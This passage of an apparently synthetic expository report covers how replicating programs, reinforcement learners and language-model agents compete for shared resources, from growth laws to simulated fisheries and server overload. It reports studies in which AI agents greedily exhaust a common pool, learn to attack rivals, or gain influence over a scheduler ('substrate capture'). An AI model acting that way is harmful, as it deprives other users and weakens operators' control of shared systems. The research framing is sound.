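# How learning systems exploit shared resources and form self-reinforcing structures

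## Shared resources, learning and self-reinforcing growth

Programs running on the same computer share its memory and processor, so whatever one program uses is unavailable to the others. In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write small programs that run in one simulated memory, and each program has to stop the others from running. One winning strategy was to replicate as fast as possible, which left the opponent without computing resources. The copies could also copy themselves, so their number grew faster as they multiplied. Later systems, of which Tierra is the best known, let such programs mutate and evolve. The success of one program changes the conditions for all of them and sometimes feeds its own further growth. Researchers now study this pattern among learning agents in simulated worlds and among agents that run on language models.

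The *shared substrate* is the memory, processors, network, environment or record that several programs or agents use and can change. An *agent* is any program or learner that acts on the substrate, and an *LLM agent* is one driven by a large language model. A *resource* is any part of the substrate that an agent needs to keep working or growing, such as free memory, processor time or food in a simulated field. Economists call a resource a *common-pool resource* when anyone present can draw on it and each use leaves less for the others. Fisheries and pastures are the usual examples, and *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) adds irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit.

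A *self-reinforcing loop* is a process in which having more of something helps you gain more of it faster. The copying program in Core War is an example. A loop can also run downwards, with each loss speeding up the next. In the simulated orchard that Perolat and colleagues built, apples grow back faster when there are more uncollected apples nearby. Each apple an agent picks therefore slows regrowth around it, and if agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the game restarts.

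The verb "exploit" has two easily confused meanings in this field. A program that fills the memory with copies exploits it as a fleet exploits a fishing ground, by using the resource up, possibly without breaking any rule. A program can also exploit a system by using it in a way its designer did not intend. In Core War, for example, one program may write instructions into another that make the victim's process work for the attacker. These two kinds of exploitation need different defenses, because a memory quota would stop a program from filling the memory but not from planting instructions, while write protection would prevent only the planting.

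### How learners change what they do

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The agent has a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action based on what the agent observes. After the agent acts, it receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Perolat and colleagues used a common version, Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the total future reward to expect from each action in each situation, counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random so that it keeps trying other actions. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best estimate for the new situation, and moves the old estimate towards that sum. For example, if the estimate for turning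 left is 5, the turn brings a reward of 1 from an apple, the best estimate from the new position is 6, and the discount is 0.9, then the sum is 6.4 and the estimate for turning left rises. It rises by the same amount whether the apple was surplus or the last one on which another agent depended, because the calculation does not include the other agent's loss.

The standard formal setting for several learners in a shared environment is the *Markov game*. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and all the players' actions, and a separate reward for each player. In the version that Perolat and colleagues used, each player sees only part of the state. Q-learning was developed for a single agent and relies on the Markov assumption that the present state and the agent's own action determine the probabilities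 of what comes next. Other learners break this assumption because their behavior changes as they learn. Heading for the east side of the map may bring high rewards early in training, when the other agents wander at random, but not once they have all learned to go there, even though the map and rules have not changed. The agent then revises its estimates and behaves differently, which changes the conditions the other agents are learning under. In *independent learning*, each agent disregards this effect, improving its own reward and treating the others as part of the environment. A lone agent in the orchard earned steadily more reward as training went on, but Perolat and colleagues found that with several agents, further learning did not necessarily raise returns.

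### Selection when nobody sets a goal

Unlike reinforcement learning, selection can work without a reward function that somebody has written. It needs replicators, which are programs or patterns that cause copies of themselves, along with differences between them that the copies inherit, and scarce resources. Schuster and Stadler (2007) stress in *Early Replicons* that a substance that merely speeds up its own production is not enough for evolution, because it must also carry encoded instructions for its replication. Heylighen (1991) points out in *The Principle of Autocatalytic Growth* that growth uses finite resources, so two configurations that live off the same resources compete, and normally the fitter one leaves nothing for the other.

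The chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster calculated how types of RNA molecule compete in a flow reactor, a vessel with a steady inflow of raw material and an outflow that removes the surplus. *Stages of Emerging Life* (Eigen and Schuster, 1982) defines each type's excess production as the rate at which it makes copies minus the rate at which it decays. A type gains share if its excess production is above the population average and loses share if it is below. As the types below the average dwindle, the average rises, and types that used to be above it fall below. In their example, five types start in equal amounts, with excess productions between 0.3 and 1.01 and an average of 0.748. The average rises to 1.01 as the best of the five takes over. A mutant with a value of 1.2 then appears and displaces it, and later another with 1.3 does the same, so the population gets better at copying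 step by step without outside direction.

What counts as an improvement depends on the environment. Eigen and Schuster describe experiments that Sol Spiegelman published in 1971, in which he put RNA from a bacterial virus into a tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks, then repeatedly moved samples to fresh solution. The RNA became shorter and replicated faster, but it lost the ability to infect bacteria. The virus must infect bacteria to reproduce in nature, but in the tubes only copying speed mattered, so the shorter molecules outcompeted the longer, infectious ones.

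### The growth law

Eigen and Schuster's calculation assumes that each copy replicates at its own pace, however many others of its kind there are. A slightly more general equation drops this assumption:

dx_i/dt = k_i x_i^p − f x_i, where f = Σ_j k_j x_j^p

Here x_i is the share of the resource that type i holds, and k_i is that type's efficiency. The *growth exponent*, p, sets how strongly a type's current size affects its further growth. The term f is a removal rate, the same for every type, that adjusts at each moment to keep the shares adding up to 1. It represents the outflow in a flow reactor, and in a computer it could represent an operating system clearing programs out of memory at random to make room.

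The equation comes from origin-of-life research. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) traces it to Eigen and Schuster's theory of the hypercycle, a ring of replicators in which each helps to copy the next, set out in papers such as *The Hypercycle* (1978). Eigen and Schuster distinguished growth with p below, at and above 1, but they classed growth with p below 1 as Darwinian, along with p = 1. In 1986 von Kiedrowski found in the laboratory a short molecule that copied itself at a rate proportional to the square root of its concentration. Szathmáry and Gladkih then corrected the classification in 1989 by showing that growth of this kind does not select the fittest (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001, *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*), a result Szathmáry called "survival of everybody".

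Dividing the equation by x_i shows why p matters so much. Per unit of what it already holds, type i grows at the rate k_i x_i^(p−1) − f. Since f is the same for all types, the type with the largest k_i x_i^(p−1) grows fastest in proportion to its size.

At p = 1 the size term drops out, leaving only efficiency, so the most efficient type wins from any starting share above zero. A small starting share only delays this. We should expect p = 1 when every copy works independently, as when each copy of a program uses its own slice of processor time to write the next copy.

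When the exponent p is below 1, larger populations grow more slowly per member. In *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, Kamimura and Kaneko (2017) argue that a rare type can always recover because a type with a very small share δ grows at a rate of about kδ^p, which for small δ exceeds any loss through removal. The shares settle in proportion to k^(1/(1−p)). At p = 1/2 this is the square of efficiency, so a type ten times as efficient as its rival becomes a hundred times as common, but the rival persists. Von Kiedrowski's molecules follow a square root because a strand and its copy stick together, and neither can serve as a template while they are paired. The number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of free strands, so when nearly all strands are in pairs, the number free to replicate is proportional to the square root of the total.

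When p is above 1, growth per unit increases with size. The simplest case is p = 2, where it takes two units to make a third. Vito Volterra pointed out in 1938 that sexually reproducing animals are an example, since males and females have to find each other. Without removal, growth at p = 2 follows x(0)/(1 − x(0)kt), which reaches infinity at the finite time 1/(x(0)k), and the type with the larger product of starting amount and efficiency gets there first. With removal, a newcomer whose share is close to zero also has a growth term close to zero, so the outflow washes it away however efficient it is. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry mention the genetic code as a possible result of such "once-and-forever selection", and they compare it to the increasing returns that the economist Brian Arthur described in knowledge-based firms. On a shared computer, this selection might occur where a large holding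 brings more than its proportional share of further growth, for instance where the agents with the most processor time can also influence how the scheduler allocates it. That would be a form of *substrate capture*, in which some agents' influence over the substrate secures them still more influence.

### A holder and a better rival

Suppose one agent holds 60% of a resource, and a rival that is 40% more efficient holds the other 40%. Then k is 1 for the first agent and 1.4 for the rival. The middle columns show the starting values of k x^(p−1).

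| Growth exponent p | Holder | Rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.56 | The holder ends up with everything |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | The rival ends up with everything |
| 1/2 | 1.29 | 2.21 | Both stay; the holder settles at about 34% |

At p = 2 the holder's lead is narrow. The two would be level if the holder had 58.3% of the resource, and with 55% the holder would lose, 0.55 against 0.63. The holder therefore wins only if its advantage in size outweighs its disadvantage in efficiency. But its lead widens by itself, because every point of share it gains raises its own growth and lowers the rival's. A rival that arrived later with 1% would need to be 99 times as efficient to draw level.

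At p = 1, the holder's share falls toward zero even though it starts at 60%, because the ratio of rival to holder begins at 2 to 3 and grows exponentially without limit. At p = 1/2, the holder's share shrinks only until its remaining units are scarce enough that each is as productive as the rival's. The squares of the two efficiencies are 1 and 1.96, so the holder's share settles at 1/2.96, or about 34%. It would settle at the same share whether it started at 5% or 95%.

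### What the equation leaves out

The equation has no term for purpose. Spiegelman's RNA had no purpose, and a program can take over a memory without representing the memory, its rivals or the idea of taking over. Some agents may have intentions, but one cannot infer them from the growth curve.

For the same reason, the equation cannot represent foresight. Its replicators cannot take less now in order to harvest more later, but learners sometimes do. In Perolat and colleagues' simulated orchard, an agent harvesting alone came close to the best possible policy and left enough apples for the stock to recover.

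The efficiencies and the exponent are also constants, whereas a learner improves with practice and whoever runs the substrate can change the terms of growth. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry suggest changing those terms for money. Under ordinary compound interest at 5%, any sum multiplies by about 148 in a century. If interest accrued on the principal raised to the power 0.95, one euro would multiply by 87 and a billion euros by only 5.5, so a small change in the exponent greatly slows the growth of large sums. TheSuggestion is speculative as monetary policy, and so is their belief that the growth law determines whether competitors coexist or undergo selection, whatever they are made of.

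Competition in the growth law continues because something keeps removing units. *Struggle for Existence* (2018) points out that a logistic model, in which growth only slows as the population approaches a ceiling, does not produce survival of the fittest. If a computer's memory were full and never cleared, the programs in it would stay there whether or not they were efficient.

The case below p = 1 has needed the most correction. Types coexist in this case only if each hinders itself more than it hinders the others. Meszéna and Szathmáry show that if strands stick only to their own kind, the rare type has an advantage, but if all strands stick to one another equally, all types slow down together and the more efficient type drives out the rest. A memory that fills up for all programs alike also crowds them equally, so it does not protect a rare program.

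When p is below 1, the formula makes growth per unit go to infinity as a type becomes vanishingly rare, so nothing can die out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) call this an artefact in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*. They modelled the pairing of strands directly and found that a rare strand, which hardly ever meets a partner, grows exponentially at a finite maximum rate. If that rate is lower than the rate at which the existing community replaces itself, the newcomer fails, and there are definite limits to how many types can coexist.

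This bears on an apparent contradiction in the recent literature. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (2023) models competition between self-producing chemicals with different growth laws, and concludes that a type with p below 1 can exclude one with p = 1, while the reverse is impossible in principle. In the model of Kovács and colleagues, the reverse does happen: an exponential invader eliminates every type whose top speed is below its own, and where others survive alongside it, it absorbs any increase in the total. The two models differ in what happens at very small numbers. The one with a finite top speed seems more reliable there, since no single copy of anything replicates infinitely fast.

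The growth law assumes a well-mixed substrate, in which every unit can reach every other equally easily. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated two kinds of molecule, each of which helps copy the other, on a grid with at most one molecule per site. Theory for a well-mixed vessel gives p = 2. When the probability of replication was low, the simulation agreed, and the molecules multiplied faster than exponentially. When it was high, the molecules formed a solid cluster in which only those at the edge had room to copy, and the exponent dropped to about 1/2 in two dimensions and 2/3 in three. Growth was exponential when one kind replicated and decayed much more slowly than the other, and so stayed rare. The copying rule was the same throughout, so an exponent measured for a program in an empty memory may no longer apply once the memory begins to fill.

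## Separate learners that exhaust a renewable resource

A renewable resource grows back from whatever remains of it. A fish stock regrows slowly when few fish remain to breed, and slowly again when the lake is nearly full and food runs short. The usual model of this is logistic growth. For a stock S in a lake with room for 100 units, let the regrowth in each round be

0.4 S (1 − S/100)

Regrowth peaks at 10 units a round when S = 50, so no group can take more than that for long. Suppose five agents take 1.6 units each, or 8 in all. The table shows how the stock changes per round under that harvest and under a somewhat larger one.

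| Stock | Regrowth | Change if agents take 8 | Change if agents take 10.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.6 | −4.4 | −6.8 |
| 72 | 8.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| 50 | 10.0 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| 28 | 8.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| 20 | 6.4 | −1.6 | −4.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | −4.4 | −6.8 |

With a harvest of 8, regrowth equals harvest at a stock of about 72 and again at about 28. The balance at 72 is stable, since a larger stock shrinks back to it and a somewhat smaller one grows back. A stock just below 28 regrows by less than 8, so it shrinks, and the smaller stock then regrows by still less. This self-reinforcing decline makes 28 a tipping point. A single bad season could push the stock below it, and the same harvest that was sustainable at 72 would then exhaust the stock.

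If one of the five raises its take from 1.6 to 4, the total becomes 10.4, which exceeds regrowth at every stock level, so the stock no longer settles. Starting from 72, it runs out in the 64th round. The decline is easy to overlook because the stock falls by less than half a unit a round for more than twenty rounds around the midpoint, but the last 20 units go in four rounds.

### Why each learner takes more

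The agent that raised its take keeps all of the extra 2.4 units a round, while all five share the loss from the shrinking stock. According to Perolat and colleagues, economic theory predicts that each agent keeps taking as long as one more unit is worth more to it than its own share of the damage. They add that an agent that recognized this problem could not escape it alone, because it would give up its own catch and still bear the damage from everyone else's.

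In the example, the greedy agent collects about 255 units before the stock runs out. At 1.6 a round, it would need about 160 rounds to collect as much, so whether it gains by raising its harvest depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose it values each round's reward 1% less than the one before, the default in Perolat and colleagues' experiments. Taking 4 a round until the collapse is then worth about 190 units and taking 1.6 forever is worth 160, so the agent would cause the collapse even if it foresaw it perfectly.

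That calculation assumes that the other four stay at 1.6. If they are also raising their takes, an agent gains even less by waiting, because most of what it leaves goes to the others and the stock may not last. An independent Q-learner learns this without modeling the other agents. As the lake holds less in later rounds, the learner's estimate of the next round's value falls, so it takes more now, which lowers the other agents' estimates in turn.

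*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) tested this in a small simulated fishery. The lake starts with 20 tons of fish per agent. Each month, every agent asks for between 0 and 50 tons, and whatever remains after the catch doubles, up to the starting amount. When the lake is less than half full after the catch, a ton left in the water becomes two. With rewards discounted by a tenth per month, a lone agent values those two tons at 1.8 tons now, so it should leave the fish in the water. If five agents will share the two tons equally, each values its share at only 0.36 tons and should take the ton now.

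After a million training steps, five independent Q-learners each requested about 48 tons from a lake that held 100 tons of fish. They emptied it in the first month and got 20 tons each. If they had all followed the best common policy of 10 tons a month, each would have caught 120 tons over the year. Groups of 200 learners failed in the same way. The training conditions probably made the overfishing worse. Half of all actions during training were random, with an average request of about 21 tons, so each agent learned among partners who would often have overfished the lake whatever it did.

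### Twelve agents in an orchard

The fishery has one stock and one decision a month, but in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, location also matters. The chance that an empty spot produces a new apple is 10% per step with more than four apples within two squares of it, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. An empty spot in a full cluster therefore takes 10 steps on average to produce its next apple, while a spot beside a single apple takes 100. Perolat and colleagues made the main map large enough that one agent could not strip it, although several together easily could.

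The agents can also fire a beam that removes any agent in its path from the game for 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's reward, but the victim cannot pick apples while it is out, and the attacker loses time aiming.

A single agent's reward is a poor measure of how the group is doing, so the researchers introduced four measures. Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so it equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, which is low if they pick everything early and then find nothing. Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out.

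For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered at first, then gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples. They also stopped using the beam because it gained them nothing. Apples remained plentiful during this period. Between roughly episodes 900 and 1,500, each agent became so good at harvesting that together they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when the agents moved at random.

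The recovery after episode 1,500 came from fighting. When apples were scarce, agents learned that hitting a rival with the beam left more for themselves, and they later did so even when apples were plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their starting levels. The beam in effect reduced the number of harvesters. Similarly, if one of the four moderate agents in the regrowth model sat out, the harvest would fall from 10.4 to 8.8, and a stock still above 33 would settle at about 67. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended, even late in training.

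This saved the orchard, but the agents collected less than they could have. Late in training, each agent collected more by using the beam, however many others used it, so the stable outcome was for all of them to use it. The group would have collected the most if seven agents had not used it.

Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. It learned to guard a small territory and kept a healthy stock of apples there, while the other eleven depleted most of the rest of the map. The armed agent covered less ground but collected more apples. It was nearly the sole owner of its territory, so it bore nearly all of the loss from picking too much there.

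When all twelve agents had the beam, the inequality of their rewards depended on the map's layout. On maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the reward for a long time. Its lead faded if the regions were equally productive, but if apples grew faster in one region, the other agents never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no inner walls, learning first brought no such advantage. Exclusion protected the stock but made rewards less equal, especially where the ground was easy to defend.

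### Populations that never start again

Perolat and colleagues restored the orchard after every episode, so the agents lost at most the rest of an episode when it collapsed, and they could learn from hundreds of collapses. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier removed the reset in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023). They ran thousands of agents on a grid of 200 by 400 squares for a million steps. Food grew back faster near other food, as in the orchard, but a little also appeared at random, so a bare patch could recover.

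These agents had no reward to maximize. Eating raised an agent's energy. An agent died if its energy fell too low, and produced an offspring next to it if its energy stayed high enough for long enough. Each offspring received a slightly mutated copy of the parent's neural network. Researchers call this *neuroevolution*, the improvement of neural networks by mutation and selection.

Food and population rose and fell in turn, as prey and predators do. When food was plentiful, the agents multiplied and ate it down, and many then starved, which let the food return. In three of the five runs, the cycle ended in collapse. Hamon and colleagues report that, in the run they examined most closely, overpopulation nearly wiped out the food and more careful foraging spread afterwards.

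Two strategies then coexisted. Some agents traveled in nearly straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed near a patch and ate sparingly, letting the food spread around them. When the researchers tested 50 evolved agents alone in small arenas, nine ate less readily where food was dense than where it was scarce. Allowing the agents to reproduce during the test raised consumption, which the researchers take as a sign that the sparing agents become greedier around others. After the initial rush, the groups' consumption slowed again.

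Selection without a reward can therefore produce restraint, possibly because offspring are born beside their parents and inherit the patch, although Hamon and colleagues did not test that explanation. The restraint was also observed in a run whose population survived. Three of the five populations died out, and selection could no longer favor careful foragers in them.

### Language models in the fishery

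Agents that run on language models can read the rules of a fishery before they catch anything, so in principle they could learn to avoid a collapse without experiencing one. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a set of games called GovSim to test whether this helps. In the fishing game, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months. The other two games use the same arithmetic. In the pasture game, the agents decide how many sheep to graze, and each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month. In the pollution game, they run factories, and each pallet of goods they produce pollutes 1% of a river.

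A full lake can sustain a monthly catch of 10 tons per agent indefinitely, but it also has a tipping point, and a group fishing at that limit has no margin. If the lake drops to 90 tons and the agents keep taking 10 each, it holds 80 tons the next month, then 60, then 20, and then nothing.

Across the three games, GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, keeping the resource from running out for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the smaller models used up the resource in the first month or soon after. Adding one newcomer instructed to pursue only its own profit cut GPT-4o's successes to 5.

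Piatti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor foresight. When they asked models in isolation to choose a sustainable catch, no model did so more than 30% of the time, and the models that did so more often also kept their resource alive longer. Groups that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more. A one-sentence reminder that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount prolonged survival by four months on average. The researchers present this reminder as the moral question "what if everybody does that?", but it also includes the threshold, so it may have helped simply because the agent no longer had to calculate it. The models also did better with fish than with sheep or pallets, which incentives cannot explain because they were identical.

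Newer models calculate better, but they don't always preserve a shared resource. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents share a pool of $120 that doubled each round. Among equal agents, GPT-5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 preserved the pool in all five runs, but o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did so in only two. The incentive to take more was small, since taking three dollars earned an agent 1 and reduced its own share of what remained by 0.75. Borah then let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much as it liked. With a king, GPT-5 lost the pool in every run, after about four rounds on average, and o3 lost it in three of five.

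GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, yet it emptied the pool almost at once in the game with a king, so poor arithmetic does not explain these losses. Across six models, the pool tended to run out sooner when the king took a larger share of what remained (the correlation between that share and how long the pool lasted was −0.93). Similarly, when the fifth agent raised its take from 1.6 to 4, the restraint of the other four could not save the stock.

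Scarcity has a similar effect. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each agent needed seven units a round. An agent that could not meet this need from its catch or savings dropped out for good, so an agent about to starve gained nothing by leaving fish for the next round. When the lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents together needed 35, 52.5% of the groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. When the lake's capacity shrank until it could yield only 28, none did, and the measure of overfishing rose from 20.8% to 54.4%.

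Rehm also turned on extended reasoning under scarcity, in groups that could vote on laws. Overfishing fell from 57.7% to 35%, and the share of groups in which nobody starved rose from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven groups in which nobody starved had expelled members. As with the beam in the orchard, the stock survived because there were fewer harvesters.

### Capacity that nobody uses

Groups can also take too little. Piatti and colleagues noticed that GPT-4-turbo tended to argue for catches below what the lake could sustain. Bharadwaj and colleagues found an extreme case when they rewarded each learner with the group's average catch, which removes the incentive to take fish at the others' expense. When half of all training actions were random, five such learners came to request only 0.2 tons each from a full lake and caught 2 tons apiece in a year. This was probably because the random requests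 of an agent's four partners totaled about 42 tons a month during training, nearly all the lake could sustain, so the agent helped the group most by abstaining. The agents continued to abstain after training, when the random requests had stopped. When only a tenth of the actions were random, the same method yielded an average of 113 tons each, although the agents divided the catch unequally.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied under-use directly, using language models and two simulated servers. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could try server A, try server B or wait. Server B handled two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds and then handled six a round, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as down. If too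 many agents chose a server, a lottery decided whose jobs it processed.

In one test, code played the first two rounds so that every group had the same history, and the 12 remaining agents then made their own choices. With the basic instructions, or with a reminder of rules already in them, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried the recovered server, A, in 1,152 decisions. The researchers then added 69 words explaining that A might start out unavailable and recover. With a detailed status report, 58% of Luna's choices and 99% of Haiku's went to A. With a compact report, about 1% did.

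In a further test, the agents saw a record of a successful job on server A. Nine jobs remained, and the two servers could finish eight. In all 24 Haiku groups that had both the explanation and the record, all nine agents chose A, which finished six jobs while B went unused. Any one agent would have been certain to succeed by switching to B, but had only a two-in-three chance at A, so the crowding was not in the agents' own interest. In the fishery, by contrast, an individual gains by taking more.

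The agents crowded because they were alike. They had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices, so they chose with the same probabilities. Nine agents choosing independently with the best common probability, about 74% for A, would finish 7.4 jobs on average. None of the five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested reached that figure after seeing the record. Four finished about six jobs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which favored the smaller server, finished 4.88. Telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not fix the crowding.

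Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised finished jobs from 6.00 to 7.25 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. When all agents in a group received the same number, Sol did worse than with no numbers. Haiku kept choosing A regardless of the numbers.

Identical agents do not necessarily benefit from predicting one another. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Scene* that an agent predicting its own copies repeats its own reasoning, so all of them reach the same prediction and respond in the same way. In GovSim without communication, agents that reasoned this way achieved a total gain of 207, while agents that used their publicly known roles to work out a division of labor achieved 400.

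### Too much or too little

The outcome in the fishery depends on the total catch, and every agent has a reason to add to it. With the servers, an agent gains by going where the others are not, because the outcome depends on how the requests are spread. Agents can therefore over-use a renewable stock even if they all reason perfectly, whereas the crowding at server A would shrink if some of the agents there acted in their own interest. Similarity between agents magnifies whichever response they share, so five copies of a cautious agent waste most of what a lake could supply, while five copies of a greedy one empty it.

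Crowding does not always cause losses, either. When every Haiku agent chose server A, no jobs were lost if only six were waiting or if the agents had another round to finish them.

Under-use is also easier for a group to undo than over-use. In the regrowth model, a group that takes 4 units a round instead of 10 forgoes 6 units each time, but its stock stands at about 89 and it can take more at any time. A group that takes 10.4 exceeds the limit by only 0.4 but eventually loses its entire stock. Under-use does not normally reinforce itself, but it can persist when agents can learn about a resource only by using it, as when no agent tried server A and so none discovered that it worked.

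### Whether prompted agents learn

The orchard's agents carried what they had learned from one episode into the next, but the agents in GovSim retain nothing between runs because their networks' weights stay fixed. Within a run they do adapt, because their prompts include a memory of earlier catches and conversations. In one run, the selfish newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after discussions with the others. Hamon and colleagues' foragers adapt in a comparable way, since each has a network with a working memory but fixed weights. However, selection changes the foragers' weights from one generation to the next, and GovSim has no equivalent process.

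Ezaki and colleagues' agents are even further from learning. Each decision started from a fresh prompt that carried over only the current report and the agent's own record of requests. The researchers estimated a model's choice probabilities from 11 groups, then used them to predict how many jobs a twelfth group would finish if the agents chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the average predictions differed from the observed averages by only 0.056 jobs, so the agents behaved, on average, like repeated draws from one fixed rule.

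Prompted agents act on a fixed policy from earlier training, although a sentence in the prompt can change what they do. So when they empty a lake, the cause cannot be the process that emptied the orchard, where each agent learned to pick faster over hundreds of episodes of individual reward. The same process would occur if a developer kept training the models in a shared environment and rewarded each one for its own catch.

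## Contests for processors, queues and budgets

Unlike a fish stock, processor time does not run down with use. A server that can process 100 requests this second can process another 100 in the next, however many programs compete for it. A computer therefore usually recovers from overload as soon as demand returns to normal. But overload can also create extra work, which keeps the server overloaded under a demand that it handled comfortably an hour earlier.

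### Overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose users send 80 requests a second to a server that can process 100. Each user's program waits one second for an answer and, if none has come, sends the request again, up to three tries in all. The server processes requests in the order they arrive and cannot detect that a program has stopped waiting. Normally, every request succeeds on its first try, and a fifth of the server's capacity is idle.

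If the server freezes for half a second, 40 requests pile up. Each still gets its answer within a second, so no program sends anything twice, and the spare capacity of 20 requests a second clears the backlog in two seconds. If the freeze lasts two seconds, 160 requests and 80 second tries pile up, which take 2.4 seconds to work through. Every new request now waits for more than a second, so the program that sent it sends it again. From then on the server receives 240 tries a second (80 first tries, 80 second and 80 third), although the freeze is over and users still make only 80 new requests a second. The queue grows until it reaches the server's limit. As long as a full queue takes more than a second to work through, the answers keep coming too late.

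The server stays overloaded because it spends almost all its capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting. If every request it processed satisfied a different waiting user, it would satisfy 100 users a second while only 80 new requests arrived, and the backlog would shrink despite the retries. Instead, the long queue makes answers late, which causes more retries and keeps the queue long.

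No program tries more than three times, which limits this loop, but the limit can be far above what the server can process. The table shows how the outcome depends on the number of new requests.

| New requests per second | Tries per second when all succeed at once | Tries per second when all need three | After a long freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 90 | The server recovers |
| 40 | 40 | 120 | It stays overloaded |
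| 80 | 80 | 240 | It stays overloaded |
| 110 | 110 | 330 | It was overloaded before the freeze |

When demand is between about 34 and 100 new requests a second, the server can be either healthy or overloaded, depending on what happened earlier. To end an overload without changing the retries, the operator would have to turn users away until no more than 33 new requests a second arrived, or raise the server's capacity above 240 tries a second. Switching off the retries is easier, because only 80 tries a second then arrive and the server can clear its backlog. Allowing one retry instead of two would not be enough, since the resulting 160 tries a second would still exceed the server's capacity of 100.

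In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021) named such episodes after the metastable state in physics, which persists until a large enough disturbance ends it. Drawing on a decade of experience with very large computer systems, they found that metastable failures had caused outages of minutes to hours at large internet companies. These failures can occur without any broken hardware, configuration error or software bug. The root cause was often a feature that makes the system more efficient or more reliable, such as retrying. Resending a lost message repairs a small fault, but a program that gets no answer cannot tell whether the message was lost or the server is busy.

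Ordinary overload also slows a system down, but Haeberlen (2025) explains in *Modeling Metastability* that in a metastable failure, the amount of work the system completes does not recover once the burst of requests, loss of machines or other initial shock has passed.

The examples in the 2021 paper were simplified versions of failures at Facebook, so the problem might have been peculiar to one company. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports from organizations of all sizes and studied 22 metastable failures in depth. Their search shows that the problem was not limited to Facebook, but it cannot establish what fraction of all outages are metastable, because many organizations never publish their incidents. Brooker (2021), an engineer who reviewed the original paper on his blog, objected that it overstated its novelty,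 since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of such problems. Their independent discovery of the phenomenon makes it more credible.

Predicting these failures is harder than explaining them afterwards. In 2021, Bronson and colleagues knew of improvised fixes for past failures, but considered a systematic defense against unknown ones an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining formulas from queueing theory with simulations and emulated services to find the conditions under which a service is vulnerable. For the server above, these conditions depend only on its capacity, the demand, the waiting time and the number of tries. But a real service consists of many servers that call one another, each with its own settings, and a retry at one level can set off several more at the next.

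The fishery had a similar tipping point. Unlike a lake that has lost its fish to overfishing, though, the server loses only time and regains its full capacity as soon as the retries stop. The growth law from the beginning of the report explains little here, because all the programs are worse off and none gains a larger share at the others' expense. The same arithmetic would apply to LLM agents that share a tool and repeat every failed call.

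### Five agents on one server

In the retry example, each user wants only one answer, but agents can also overload a server by requesting more computing power than they need to finish, because the extra improves their results. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five LLM agents that produced images, text, video, code and voice. The agents shared a server with 20 teraflops of computing power per round (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). Each agent could request between 2 and 8 teraflops, and its quality score rose with the amount it received.

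If the requests totaled 20 teraflops or less, every agent got what it requested. If they totaled more, the server multiplied each request by (20/total)². Five requests for 4 teraflops fit exactly. Five requests for 8 total 40, so the server cuts each to a quarter, which gives every agent 2 and leaves half of the server's power unused. Each agent would have received the same amount if all five had requested the minimum.

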